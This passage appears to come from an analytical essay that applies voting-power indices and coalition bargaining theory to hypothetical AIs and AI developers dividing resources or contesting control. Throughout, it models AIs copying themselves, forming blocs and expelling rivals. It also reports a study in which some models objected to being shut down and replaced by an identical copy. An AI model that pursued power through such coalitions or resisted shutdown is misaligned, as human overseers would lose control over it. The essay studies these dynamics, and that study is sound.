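Finding a profitable split is hard in theory. Aziz and colleagues show that even deciding whether one exists is *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can always do it quickly unless P = NP. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) places the problem in a class that most computer scientists think is even harder.

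Finding a profitable split seems much easier in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way to divide a player's weight into two whole numbers. They found at least one profitable split in over 95.5 percent of games for the Shapley–Shubik index, and in over 92.5 percent for Penrose–Banzhaf. Most splits reduced the player's power, so a player that splits without doing the calculation will probably lose power.

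These percentages may not carry over to AI developers, because the players in the random games had fairly similar weights and the quota could be anything from zero to the total weight. A player also can't tell which splits are profitable when the quota is uncertain, as it would be in a contest of strength.

An AI might make thousands of copies, not two. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, allow for this by comparing "big" players, which have several votes and can split, with "small" players, which have one vote each and can't. They prove limits on the big players' combined power relative to their share of the votes:

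| Index | Highest possible ratio of the big players' power to their share of the votes |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2 |
| Deegan–Packel | At most 3 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | No limit |

The limits apply however the big players split, because splitting doesn't change their total number of votes. If they have 20 percent of the votes, no combination of splits can give them more than 40 percent of the Shapley–Shubik power.

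The lack of a limit for Penrose–Banzhaf comes from games with one big player and very many small ones. In an example from Gafni and colleagues, one player has 3,200 votes, 64,000 others have one each, and the quota is half the total. Like the AI with 400 votes among 600 single voters, the big player has practically all the Penrose–Banzhaf power, though it holds only 1/21 of the votes. Its Shapley–Shubik score is only 5 percent. If it split into 3,200 players with one vote each, it would lose 20/21 of its Penrose–Banzhaf power but almost none of its Shapley–Shubik power.

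The big players' Shapley–Shubik power has no corresponding lower limit. Suppose one AI has 100 votes, 100 others have one each, and a decision must be unanimous. The large AI has half of the votes and 1/101 of the power. If it splits into 100 AIs with one vote each, together they have half the power, about fifty times as much as it had before.

A player can lose just as badly by splitting. If two AIs have 100 votes each and the quota is 101, each has a veto and half the power. An AI that splits into 100 copies is left with 1/101 of the power, because its rival needs only one copy and can choose whichever demands the least. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that splitting can never reduce the big players' combined Shapley–Shubik power by more than half. They checked this for every game in which the big players and the small players each have fewer than 25 votes, about 5.8 million games. In the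 worst case, splitting divided the big players' power by 1.96. The conjecture gives an individual player little protection, because it limits only the combined loss. In the example with two AIs, the rival gains all the power that the splitter loses.

### A few large AIs and an ocean of small ones

If there are enough small players, it is easier to treat them as a continuous mass. Milnor and Shapley did this in 1978 in *Values of Large Games II*, calling the mass an *ocean* to suggest "the total lack of order or cohesion" among its members. The ocean joins a coalition gradually, and each large player joins at a random moment during this process. A large player's score is its chance of being pivotal, as in the Shapley–Shubik index, and the ocean gets the rest.

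Suppose two large AIs have 40 percent of the resources each, an ocean of small players has the other 20 percent, and a majority wins. A small player is pivotal if one large AI joins before half of the ocean has joined and the other joins after. This happens half the time when the players join in random order, so the ocean has 50 percent of the power and each large AI has 25 percent.

*Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019) applies this model to cryptocurrency mining, where a few large pools compete alongside many individual miners. If two pools hold 40 and 9 percent of the resources and individual miners hold the other 51 percent, the larger pool has 65 percent of the power, the smaller pool has 4 percent, and the individual miners together have 31 percent. The larger pool has more than twice as much power per unit of resources as the individual miners, which gives them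 a reason to join it.

Small miners may also have a reason to form a new pool. If the whole system is an ocean of small miners and 20 percent of it merges, the new player has 25 percent of the power. But Leonardos and colleagues find that if an existing pool already has more than about 40 percent, small miners may do worse by forming their own pool and better by joining the existing one. They conclude that decentralised mining is unlikely to last. They acknowledge that the power scores leave out miners' other motives, so the scores show where there is pressure to merge, not what miners will do.

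*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) examines how the way a reward is shared affects such mergers. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues model a blockchain in which participants commit coins instead of computing power and choose which pool to join. Every pool that reaches a threshold earns the same reward, so many pools can win at once. The members divide the reward either in proportion to their coins or according to their Shapley values, which here are their Shapley–Shubik scores within the pool.

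Proportional sharing always allows a stable outcome with the largest possible number of pools. Under Shapley sharing, the best stable outcome may have only about three-quarters as many. This holds if each large player has more than a quarter of the threshold and there are enough small players.

However, proportional sharing is more vulnerable to splitting. Suppose the threshold is 10 coins. One pool has two members with 6 coins each, and another has one member with 6 coins and four with one coin each. Each member of the first pool gets half a reward. If one of them secretly moves a coin to the second pool, both pools have 11 coins, and that member gets 5/11 of a reward from the first and 1/11 from the second, for a total of 54.5 percent of a reward.

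This trick doesn't work in the stable outcomes that Kiayias and colleagues construct for Shapley sharing. For example, suppose the threshold is 3 and a large player has 2 coins in a pool with 2 coins from the ocean. The large player gets half a reward. If it moved one coin to a pool with 4 coins from the ocean, it would earn a quarter of a reward there but lose the entire half from its original pool, which would then need all its remaining coins to reach the threshold. From other starting points, splitting can increase a player's reward under Shapley sharing too.

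AIs that share the income from many separate projects might resemble these pools. The result applies less to a struggle for control, in which only one coalition can win.

### Do copies count as one player?

All of these calculations need a list of players, and for AIs, drawing up that list takes judgement. In the game with shares of 40, 9 and 51 percent, suppose the 51 percent belongs to a million copies of one AI. If the copies act independently, together they have 31 percent of the power. If they always act as a bloc, they are a single player with a majority, which has all the power.

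Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise the same problem for the law in *How to Count AIs*. If an AI agent creates seventeen copies of itself to do a job and something goes wrong, a court may have to decide whether there was one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human owner, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals. The five-developer example uses something like thin identity, with one player for each company. Thick identity is closer to what a power index needs, because copies with the same owner could still have different goals.

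A practical test for whether to count copies as separate players is whether an outsider could win over one without the others. The Shapley–Shubik index counts orders in which one copy has joined a coalition and another hasn't. If the copies can only join together, those orders shouldn't count, and the copies should be treated as one player with their combined weight.

Sharing weights (a model's trained parameters) may not be enough to pass this test. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models that an identical copy of them was running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was them. The models said yes in under 1 percent of answers. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on statements about what "I" refers to. Versions that identified with their parameters, goals or preferences said yes in 70 to 83 percent of answers, while versions that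 identified with a single running process never did.

The answers alone don't show how copies would behave in a negotiation. Two copies that deny being the same AI might still make the same choices because they have the same goals. Hao and Ho also asked whether the model would agree to be shut down if an identical copy took over its work, which is closer to a conflict of interest. The original models agreed in 47 percent of answers, and the versions that identified with their parameters, goals or preferences agreed in 74 to 95 percent. A copy that objects to being replaced by an identical one has an interest of its own, which a rival could offer to protect.

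When it is unclear whether copies would stay together, it is safest to calculate the scores twice, counting the copies once as a single bloc and once as separate AIs. The two scores are close, at 30 and 26.7 percent, if OpenAI is split into two AIs under majority rule. But for a million copies with 51 percent of the resources, the choice affects the scores more than any plausible error in counting their chips would.

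## How the members of a winning coalition divide the gains

The Shapley–Shubik index gives SpaceXAI 13.3 percent of the power in the five-developer example, but it doesn't model developers making and refusing offers. SpaceXAI's actual share of a prize would depend on who makes the offers, what the others can expect if they refuse, and how often SpaceXAI is in the winning coalition.

### A model of offers and refusals

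The standard model of such bargaining comes from Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. For players with unequal votes, it works like this:

1. A random draw picks one player to make an offer. Each player's chance in the draw is its *proposal probability*.
2. The proposer suggests a division of the prize, which has a total value of 1.
3. The players vote. If the votes in favour reach the quota, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise the game returns to step 1.

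After a rejected offer, the game starts over. A player that expects to get v on average at the start therefore expects v after a refusal too, so it accepts any offer of at least v and refuses anything less. (Players that dislike delay accept a little less than v. Unless stated otherwise, the players here are patient, meaning that a delay barely reduces the value of what they get.) The proposer chooses the partners with the smallest combined v that complete a winning coalition, offers each of them its v, offers everyone else nothing and keeps the rest.

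When the three AIs, A, B and C, hold 45, 45 and 10 percent of the resources and any two can win, each will accept a third of the gains, so a proposer gives one partner a third and keeps two-thirds. If proposal probabilities match resources, C makes only a tenth of the offers but still expects a third of the gains. If C were willing to accept less, A and B would both prefer it as a partner, and the extra invitations would push the share it accepts back up. These shares settle when C receives an invitation 80 percent of the time, and A and B 10 percent each. C is then in 90 percent of winning coalitions, mostly as the partner receiving a third, while A and B are in 55 percent each.

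### One price for every vote

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, apply the elementary economic principle that perfect substitutes have the same price. Suppose a player with two votes wants 50 and players with one vote want 20 each. Proposers will choose two small players for a total of 40, so the large player will have to lower its demand to be included in a coalition. In the end, every vote has the same price, and expected payoffs are proportional to votes.

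Power indices give different results from the bargaining model because they count coalitions without considering what share of the gains each member would require. In an earlier version of the paper, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) compare the two approaches for a range of small games. In one game, one player has three votes, four others have one each, and four votes are needed to win. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the large player 60 percent. In the bargaining model, its expected share is three-sevenths, or 42.9 percent, which equals its share of the votes.

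The difference can be even greater. When one AI has 400 votes and 600 others have one each, the large AI's Shapley–Shubik score is 66.6 percent, but its expected payoff is only 40 percent of the prize if it makes 40 percent of the offers. If it demanded two-thirds, the small AIs would share the remaining third, and 501 of them, enough for a majority, would accept a total of just 28 percent. Any small AI making an offer would then form a majority without the large AI.

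This assumes that a proposer can sign up 501 partners as easily as one. If negotiating with hundreds of AIs is slow, or some of them can't be trusted to keep a deal, the large AI can demand a larger share of the gains for delivering 400 votes at once, and the index may then be more accurate.

Snyder and colleagues also identify an exception to their rule. If all players propose equally often, a player with very little weight can earn more than its share because it sometimes proposes. Even a dummy, a player whose vote never changes the outcome, can earn something. In the EEC's Council of 1958, Luxembourg would make one offer in six, give its partners five-sevenths of the prize and keep two-sevenths, for an expected payoff of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. But this result requires Luxembourg to make offers, and the voting rule that made it a dummy applied to proposals from the European Commission.

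### When votes don't have one price

Montero, in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* (2017), points out that the 2005 proof covers only enlarged games with several copies of each player. Copying players can change a game substantially, for example by removing a veto. The large player has a veto in [3; 2, 1, 1], but no player has one when everyone is duplicated to form [6; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

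Montero gives an exact condition for payoffs to be proportional to weights in the original game, assuming that proposal probabilities are also proportional to weights. First, list the winning coalitions with the smallest total weight. These are the cheapest if every vote costs the same. Then look for a lottery over these coalitions that gives every player the same chance of being a member. Proportional payoffs are possible if such a lottery exists, and impossible if it doesn't. Formally, each listed coalition S needs a number λ(S) of zero or more such that:

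for every player i, the sum of λ(S) over the listed coalitions that include i = 1

Dividing the λ's by their total turns them into the probabilities of the lottery. The condition means that supply and demand balance at the common price. If they don't, some players get too many invitations and others too few, and prices have to change.

In the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], players A, B, C and D have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs five votes to win. The minimal winning coalitions are AB, AC and BCD. A is in the first two and D is only in the third, so A and D have equal chances of being in the winning coalition only if BCD forms half the time. B and C would then have an average chance of three-quarters. They are in excess demand because A needs one of them and D needs both.

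The actual payoffs are 5/14 for A, 4/14 each for B and C, and 1/14 for D. B and C each get 28.6 percent, more than their 25 percent share of the votes. A gets 35.7 percent with 37.5 percent of the votes, and D gets 7.1 percent with 12.5 percent of the votes.

D makes an eighth of the offers, giving B and C 4/14 each and keeping 6/14. B and C together make half of the offers and include D in half of those, giving it 1/14. D's expected payoff is therefore (1/8 × 6/14) + (1/4 × 1/14) = 1/14.

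Montero applied the condition to Snyder and colleagues' data on 378 governments in 14 countries from 1946 to 2001. The model predicts proportional payoffs in 262 cases, or about 69 percent. Without the trivial cases, in which one party has a majority or all the parties that matter are equal, the figure is about 59 percent. It ranges from 28 percent in Italy to 100 percent in Australia and Austria. These percentages describe the model's predictions and don't measure what the parties actually received.

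When the condition fails, most large players still get roughly their share, but the smallest ones often get much less than theirs. In [9; 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1], the player with five votes has an expected payoff about twelve times that of a player with one. In the Belgian parliament of 1972, [13; 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 1], the parties with 7 and 6 votes each have an expected payoff of 28 percent, although the larger one can complete more coalitions and proposes more often. No other party ever invites the party with one vote into a coalition, so its expected payoff of 1.8 percent comes entirely from the rare occasions when it proposes.

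### The five developers

The five-developer game, [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1], meets Montero's condition. Each of its seven minimal winning coalitions has four votes, and every developer belongs to four of them. A lottery that picks each coalition with probability 1/7 therefore includes every developer with probability 4/7. Each vote is worth a seventh of the prize, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect 2/7 each, or 28.6 percent, and Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI expect 1/7 each, or 14.3 percent.

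These payoffs follow the minimal integer weights, and Montero's condition assumes that proposal probabilities do too. The expected payoffs are the same if a developer's chance to propose depends instead on its chips, which is arguably more likely. In that case, OpenAI makes 28.4 percent of the offers, Anthropic 19.4 percent and SpaceXAI 10.0 percent.

To see why, let v be a developer's expected payoff, p its proposal probability, and r the chance that someone else proposes and invites it. The four votes in a winning coalition cost 4/7 in total. A proposer supplies v's worth of these votes itself, so it pays its partners 4/7 − v and keeps 1 − (4/7 − v), which equals 3/7 + v. A partner gets v, and a developer outside the coalition gets nothing. Therefore:

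v = p(3/7 + v) + rv

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the developer's total chance of being in the winning coalition:

p + r = 1 − 3p/(7v)

For a small developer, v is 1/7 and this chance is 1 − 3p. For a large one, v is 2/7 and the chance is 1 − 1.5p. A developer that proposes more often must be in fewer winning coalitions, because otherwise it would earn more than its price.

| Developer | Proposes | Receives an invitation | In the winning coalition | Expected payoff |
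| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.9% | 57.3% | 28.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 35.4% | 61.2% | 28.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 22.3% | 41.7% | 14.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 35.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 59.8% | 69.9% | 14.3% |

Proposers can produce exactly these invitation rates by varying their choice among several coalitions that require them to give up equally little. The two large developers then form a coalition with each other about 19 percent of the time.

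SpaceXAI is in about 70 percent of winning coalitions and Anthropic in about 42 percent. Their average payoffs are equal, but Anthropic's is riskier. Anthropic gets nothing in 58 percent of cases and four-sevenths of the prize whenever it proposes, while SpaceXAI gets nothing in 30 percent of cases and usually gets a seventh. An AI that dislikes risk would therefore prefer SpaceXAI's position, even though SpaceXAI has only about half as many chips as Anthropic.

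The result also holds if all five developers propose equally often, as the table of games in Snyder and colleagues' 2001 version confirms. It no longer holds if a small developer makes more than a quarter of the offers, or a large developer more than two-fifths. For the small developer, r would have to be negative to keep its payoff down to 1/7, which is impossible, so its payoff rises.

The proposer's bonus of 3/7 may be too high for real negotiators. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people divided a sum among three players by majority rule. The divisions became more equal as the game became more complex.

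A quota of two-thirds changes the payoffs because the resulting game, [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], fails Montero's condition. The winning coalitions with no spare members are the two large developers with either Anthropic or Meta, and one large developer with all three small ones. SpaceXAI is therefore useful only when Anthropic and Meta have both joined, while either of those two can also complete a coalition with the two large developers. If proposal probabilities follow compute, the two large developers expect 26.5 percent of the gains each, Anthropic and Meta 20.6 percent each, and SpaceXAI 5.8 percent. SpaceXAI's Shapley–Shubik score at this quota is 10.0 percent, about 1.7 times its expected share.

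### Why a veto is worth so much

The argument about substitutes doesn't apply to a veto player, because nobody can replace it. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the large player has a veto and needs just one of the other two. Let v be its price and u the price of each small player. When it proposes, it pays u to one partner. When a small player proposes, that player has to pay it v. So:

v = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

This simplifies to v = 1 − u for any p above zero. But the three prices must add up to 1, so v = 1 − 2u as well. Both equations hold only if u is zero, so the veto player takes everything.

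*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) compares the small players' competition for a place in the coalition to price competition between two sellers of the same product. Each small player would accept a little less than the other to avoid being left out, until neither asks for anything. The veto player can wait for this to happen because no deal can go ahead without its consent.

Impatience limits the veto player's advantage. If all three players propose equally often and each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 10 percent, the veto player's expected share of the prize is 73 percent. If the reduction is 1 percent per round, its expected share is 96 percent.

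Among the five developers, a quota of 75 percent gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind a veto each, but they still need two of the three small developers. Each small developer has a Shapley–Shubik score of 10 percent but can expect almost nothing when the bargainers are patient, because any one of the three can be left out. The two veto players divide the prize in proportion to how often each proposes. If how often they propose depends on compute, OpenAI gets about 52 percent and Google DeepMind 48.

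The small developers can remedy this by merging. If Meta and SpaceXAI put one AI in charge of all their compute, no coalition can reach 75 percent without it. The new AI then also has a veto and can expect about a third of the prize, while Anthropic becomes a dummy.

When all five developers have a veto, as at a quota of 95 percent, each one's expected payoff equals its probability of making the proposal. SpaceXAI would expect 10 percent if proposal probabilities are proportional to compute and 20 percent if they are equal. Under majority rule, its expected payoff is the same in both cases.

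In the model, players reach agreement in the first round whatever the quota, but real negotiators may not. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes games in which copies of GPT-4.1 represented three groups and voted on a single offer. They passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, all at one group's expense, but only two under unanimity, both of which benefited everyone. The games allowed no second offer, so they don't test whether patience would have helped, but a veto is worth little to an AI if it mostly prevents agreements.

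### The nucleolus

A different line of reasoning, with no proposers or rounds, leads to the same payoffs for the five developers. Take any division of the prize among all the players. A winning coalition could have had the whole prize for itself, so its *excess*, or complaint, is the amount it is missing:

excess of a winning coalition = 1 − the total its members receive

The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second-largest, and so on.

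Each of the five developers belongs to four of the seven minimal winning coalitions. Adding up what all seven coalitions receive therefore counts every developer's share four times, so the sum is 4 however the gains are divided, and the average coalition gets 4/7. At least one coalition must get 4/7 or less, so the largest complaint can't be below 3/7. It equals 3/7 only if all seven coalitions get exactly 4/7. In that case the three small developers must have equal shares, because swapping one for another must not change a coalition's total. The two large developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, must have equal shares for the same reason. Together they get 4/7, so each gets 2/7, which leaves 1/7 for each small developer.

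Even under this division, each of the seven coalitions could do better on its own, so it is unclear whether any agreement would last.

Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, explains why the two approaches agree. The coalitions with the largest complaint are the ones whose members require the smallest total share from a proposer. At the nucleolus, a lottery over these coalitions gives every player who requires a positive share the same chance of membership. No player is in excess demand, so no player's required share needs to change.

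This reading also works without a proposer. If the members of a coalition divide the whole prize in proportion to their prices, OpenAI gets half of it in any minimal winning coalition it belongs to, and SpaceXAI gets a quarter in any of its own. If each is a member 4/7 of the time, their expected shares are again 2/7 and 1/7. This matters for AIs because it is possible that no one has the right to make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

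Montero (2001) proves in *The Nucleolus as a Consistent Power Index in Noncooperative Majority Games* that if players propose with probabilities equal to their nucleolus shares, their expected payoffs equal those shares too. The Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices lack this property. For example, in the game [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik index assigns two-thirds to the largest player and one-sixth to each of the others, but no set of proposal probabilities produces those expected payoffs.

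Montero's case for the nucleolus is strongest when players divide a prize by majority vote. Most of the bargaining models that justify the Shapley–Shubik index for such games require everyone to agree, which is odd for a majority decision. But the nucleolus can give nothing to a player that isn't a dummy. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] it gives a third to each of the first three players and zero to the last. With a quota of two-thirds, it gives SpaceXAI zero and each of the other four developers a quarter. Montero defends such results by comparing the player to a good in excess supply, for which a price of zero is sensible. The bargaining model's 5.8 percent seems a better estimate of SpaceXAI's share if it has any chance to make offers.

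Kurz, Napel and Nohn (2014) prove in *The nucleolus of large majority games* that, under suitable conditions, the nucleolus approaches the players' weights when there are many small players. Their result is similar to the Penrose limit theorem.

### The power to propose

Kalandrakis (2006), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, shows that any division of the prize can be the players' expected payoffs, given the right probabilities of each player making the offer. This holds however patient the players are, and under any voting rule in which adding members never makes a winning coalition lose.

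A working version, Kalandrakis (2004), includes an extreme case. One player can pass any proposal alone, and the votes of the other two never matter. The first player values a payoff one round later at only three-quarters as much. If it makes just one offer in 33, it expects a ninth of the prize, and the other two expect four-ninths each. When one of them proposes, it only has to give the first player what waiting is worth, which is three-quarters of a ninth, or a twelfth. (Kalandrakis gives the proposal probability as one in 36, which doesn't quite produce these payoffs.)

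Patience matters a lot in this example. A perfectly patient dictator would take the whole prize if it had any chance to propose, since it could reject every offer until its turn came.

The five-developer game has no dictator or veto player under majority rule, so proposal rights can shift payoffs even when everyone is patient. Suppose Anthropic makes 40 percent of the offers and the others make 15 percent each. Anthropic then expects 25.0 percent of the prize, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect 23.1 percent each, and Meta and SpaceXAI expect 14.4 percent each. The others never include Anthropic in their coalitions because they would have to give it too large a share, so its whole payoff comes from its own offers, in which it keeps 62.5 percent. Any developer that made every offer, even SpaceXAI, would take the whole prize.

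Kalandrakis adds that votes still matter when proposal probabilities stay fixed, but their effect is limited. If two players propose equally often and are even slightly impatient, no voting rule leaves either of them with nothing.

All of these results assume that players ignore earlier rounds. Kalandrakis notes that far more outcomes are possible if players can reward and punish past behaviour, and that five patient players are enough for this under majority rule. AIs with perfect records of earlier offers might well use such strategies, and then the figures of 2/7 and 1/7 would describe only one equilibrium among many.

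### Who would make the offers among AIs?

If states set up an AI council by treaty, they could specify in its rules who gets to propose. Kalandrakis mentions that the presidency of the EU's Council rotated equally between large and small countries, although their votes were unequal. For the five developers, equal turns at proposing would matter little under majority rule but a great deal under unanimity. A small developer should therefore care more about its right to propose when the quota is high.

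Without formal rules, informal advantages determine how the gains are divided. Kalandrakis' examples are senior committee members whom nobody interrupts, students who are both loud and eloquent, and donors who can pay for political campaigns. AIs might gain similar advantages from speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one.

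An AI with more compute to spare for a negotiation could perhaps answer sooner, and would then make a larger share of the accepted offers if its partners took the first offer they received. But accepting an offer because it came first is a mistake that a capable AI might avoid when bargaining over something important. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, a partner accepts an offer because it matches what the partner could get by waiting, regardless of whether it came first.

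Other experiments suggest that an opening offer can influence a deal even when nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market of language models affected the other side's opening offers too, although those agents didn't have to respond to it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that final agreements between language models depended heavily on opening offers and much less on what each side valued. An AI that always made the first offer could therefore gain an advantage both from its own proposals and from their influence on counteroffers.

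The proposer's offer in the model also goes straight to a vote and nobody can change it, a power that an AI may lack. Outside a formal council, SpaceXAI could respond to an offer of one-seventh by approaching someone else before the first deal was final. Baron and Ferejohn also considered an *open rule*, which allows amendments before the vote. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, by Britz and Gersbach, re-examines this version and finds that delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. So freedom to make counteroffers doesn't necessarily help the weaker players.

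Finally, AIs might bargain many times, and the winners could use their gains to control the next agenda. Montero considers a series of games in which each player's expected payoff in one game becomes its proposal probability in the next. If the five developers start with proposal probabilities equal to their compute shares, their expected payoffs in the first game are 2/7 for each large developer and 1/7 for each small one. Those payoffs become the proposal probabilities for the second game, which produces the same payoffs. Anthropic's extra chips would give it more chances to propose than SpaceXAI in the first game, but no advantage in later games.

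## Whether a winning coalition holds together

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the game ends as soon as an offer gets enough votes. Outside a parliament, an agreement might not be final. AIs that had agreed on how to divide resources could still drop a partner, or leave for a better offer, before the resources were handed out.

### The size principle

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", which is known as the *size principle*. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) traces how Riker derived it from the mathematics of *zero-sum* games, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose.

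When any majority can take what the others have, each member a coalition doesn't need leaves less to take and more players to share it. Suppose five players have one unit each. A coalition of three takes two units from the other two players, and its members gain two-thirds of a unit each. If they admit a fourth member, they can take only one unit, and each gains a quarter. A coalition of all five has nobody to take from and gains nothing.

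Riker expected larger coalitions where information is poor. In one of his examples, two blocs of 48 members compete for five independent members, and a bloc needs three of them for a majority of the 101 members. A bloc that can't be sure who will accept makes offers to four or five. AIs that had to guess at each other's resources would have the same reason to recruit an extra partner.

Damiani notes that Riker never proved the principle rigorously, and Hardin's *Hollow Victory* (1976) shows that it holds only for a very restricted class of zero-sum games. In a five-player game that Hardin discusses, three winners can take 60 from the other two, or 20 each. Four winners can take only 50 from the fifth. But the fourth member may agree to lose 28 to be included, because the player left outside loses 50. The other three then share 78, or 26 each, so they prefer to keep a member they don't need.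 A weak AI might likewise give up resources to join a coalition that would otherwise take more from it.

Hardin also found that roll-call votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle. Most laws aren't zero-sum, though, so the House is a poor test of what rivals would do when dividing a fixed stock of resources.

Riker mostly treated the members of a coalition as equals. If their weights differ and they share the gains in proportion to those weights, each member wants the lightest coalition that still wins. Among the five developers, the lightest winning coalition is Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 3,194 thousand H100e against a quota of 3,064 thousand. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* describes earlier work by Brams and Fishburn, who found that smaller players usually have less bargaining power when minimal winning coalitions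 form, but that the trend reverses if only some of those coalitions form.

### Why someone can always make a better offer

Shepsle argues in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* that some forces push coalitions towards minimal size but can't keep them there. For example, suppose two of the five developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agree to take half of a prize each. Anthropic and Meta, who would get nothing, can offer OpenAI 60 percent and keep 20 percent each. All three gain, and together they have a majority. Google DeepMind can then offer Anthropic and Meta 25 percent each and keep half for itself. OpenAI, now excluded, can outbid that offer.

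The *core* is the set of divisions under which no coalition could give all its members more by acting alone. Since any winning coalition can take the whole prize, a division is in the core only if every winning coalition's members together already receive all of it.

Under majority rule, no division of the prize among the five developers meets this condition, so the core is empty. The amounts received by the seven minimal winning coalitions would have to add up to at least seven prizes, but each developer belongs to four of these coalitions, so the amounts always add up to four.

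The core is empty in every weighted voting game without a veto player. If a player without a veto receives anything, the others can win without it and share what it had, so only veto players can receive anything in a core division. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which four parties divide $100 million. The core is empty in the original game but not when the required majority is raised to 80 percent. Every winning coalition then needs both party A and party B, and any division of the whole sum between those two is in the core.

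For the five developers, the core at a quota of 75 percent consists of all the ways to split the prize between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both have a veto. At 95 percent everyone has a veto, so every division is in the core, however unequal. A high quota therefore makes a deal stable once the parties reach it, even if it was hard to reach.

### A custom about prices

An empty core doesn't mean that anything can happen. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of coalitions with a book in 1944, looked for a set of divisions that could hold together as a group. One division *dominates* another if some winning coalition's members would all get more in it. A *stable set* has two properties:

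- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- Every division outside the set is dominated by at least one division in it.

The five-developer game has a stable set with seven divisions, one for each minimal winning coalition. In each, the coalition's members divide the prize as in the bargaining model, so a large developer gets half, a small one gets a quarter, and everyone outside the coalition gets nothing.

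This set is stable. When one of the seven divisions replaces another, the only developers that gain are those outside the old coalition and inside the new one. The old coalition had a majority, so the developers outside it lack one and can't force the change.

One of the seven divisions dominates any other division. In any other division, some developers get less than their price of a half or a quarter. If these developers have a majority, some of them can form a minimal winning coalition in which each gets its full price, and the resulting division dominates the original. If they don't, the remaining developers have a majority and each already gets at least its price. The prices in a minimal winning coalition add up to the whole prize, so the original division would have to be one of the seven, which contradicts the assumption that it isn't.

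The stable set explains why OpenAI might refuse the 60 percent. The division 60/20/20 is outside the set, and Google DeepMind's reply of 50/25/25 is inside it, so if OpenAI accepted 60 percent, it would give up a half that looks secure and face a good chance of ending up with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a "standard of behavior", an accepted custom about what each kind of partner is worth. Nothing in the theory makes anyone follow that custom, so OpenAI could still take the 60 percent if it expected to collect before Google DeepMind could reply.

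There may also be several possible customs. Suppose any two of the AIs A, B and C can win. In one stable set, every winning pair splits the prize equally. In another, C always gets exactly a tenth, and A and B divide the rest in any way they like. If A and B both expect C to get a tenth, neither has to give C a third of the prize. The theory allows both customs, so it can't be used to predict which one AIs would adopt.

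### When nobody can promise anything

A stable set still assumes that coalition members keep their promises about the division. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) drops that assumption. It is about rule by a small group in a country without strong institutions, where members can't commit to a division or to not purging each other later.

Each player has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half of the total can expel everyone else for good. Any subgroup of the survivors with more than half of the *remaining* power can then expel the rest, and this can happen again after each expulsion. When the expulsions stop, the survivors share the prize by a fixed rule that favours the relatively strong, for example in proportion to their power.

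With two players, the stronger expels the weaker and takes everything, so a pair is never safe unless its members are exactly equal.

If no player is stronger than the other two together, any two of three players could expel the third. The stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join and all three stay. Suppose A, B and C have 46, 44 and 10 percent of the resources. C is safe because B needs it as protection against A. If the survivors share in proportion to their power, C gets a tenth. It could get a third by threatening to change partners if coalitions held together, but here the threat fails because a coalition of two is worth nothing to its weaker member.

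Acemoglu and colleagues then add a fourth player, so the players' powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win.

1. The player with 10 can win with any one partner, but would then expel that partner.
2. It can also win with any two partners, but even the strongest two have only 9 between them, so it would expel both.
3. The players with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together, which is enough to win. None of them is stronger than the other two combined, so none needs to fear the next round.

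The three weakest players therefore expel the strongest. But with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only safe group of three is 4, 7 and 10, and it expels the weakest player instead.

In general, a coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. Single players are self-enforcing by definition, so one can start with them and work up to pairs, triples and larger groups. Among the coalitions that are both winning and self-enforcing, the one with the least total power rules, because all its members prefer it to any more powerful candidate. Those who would belong to both get a larger share in the less powerful one, and those who would belong only to the less powerful one would get nothing in the other.

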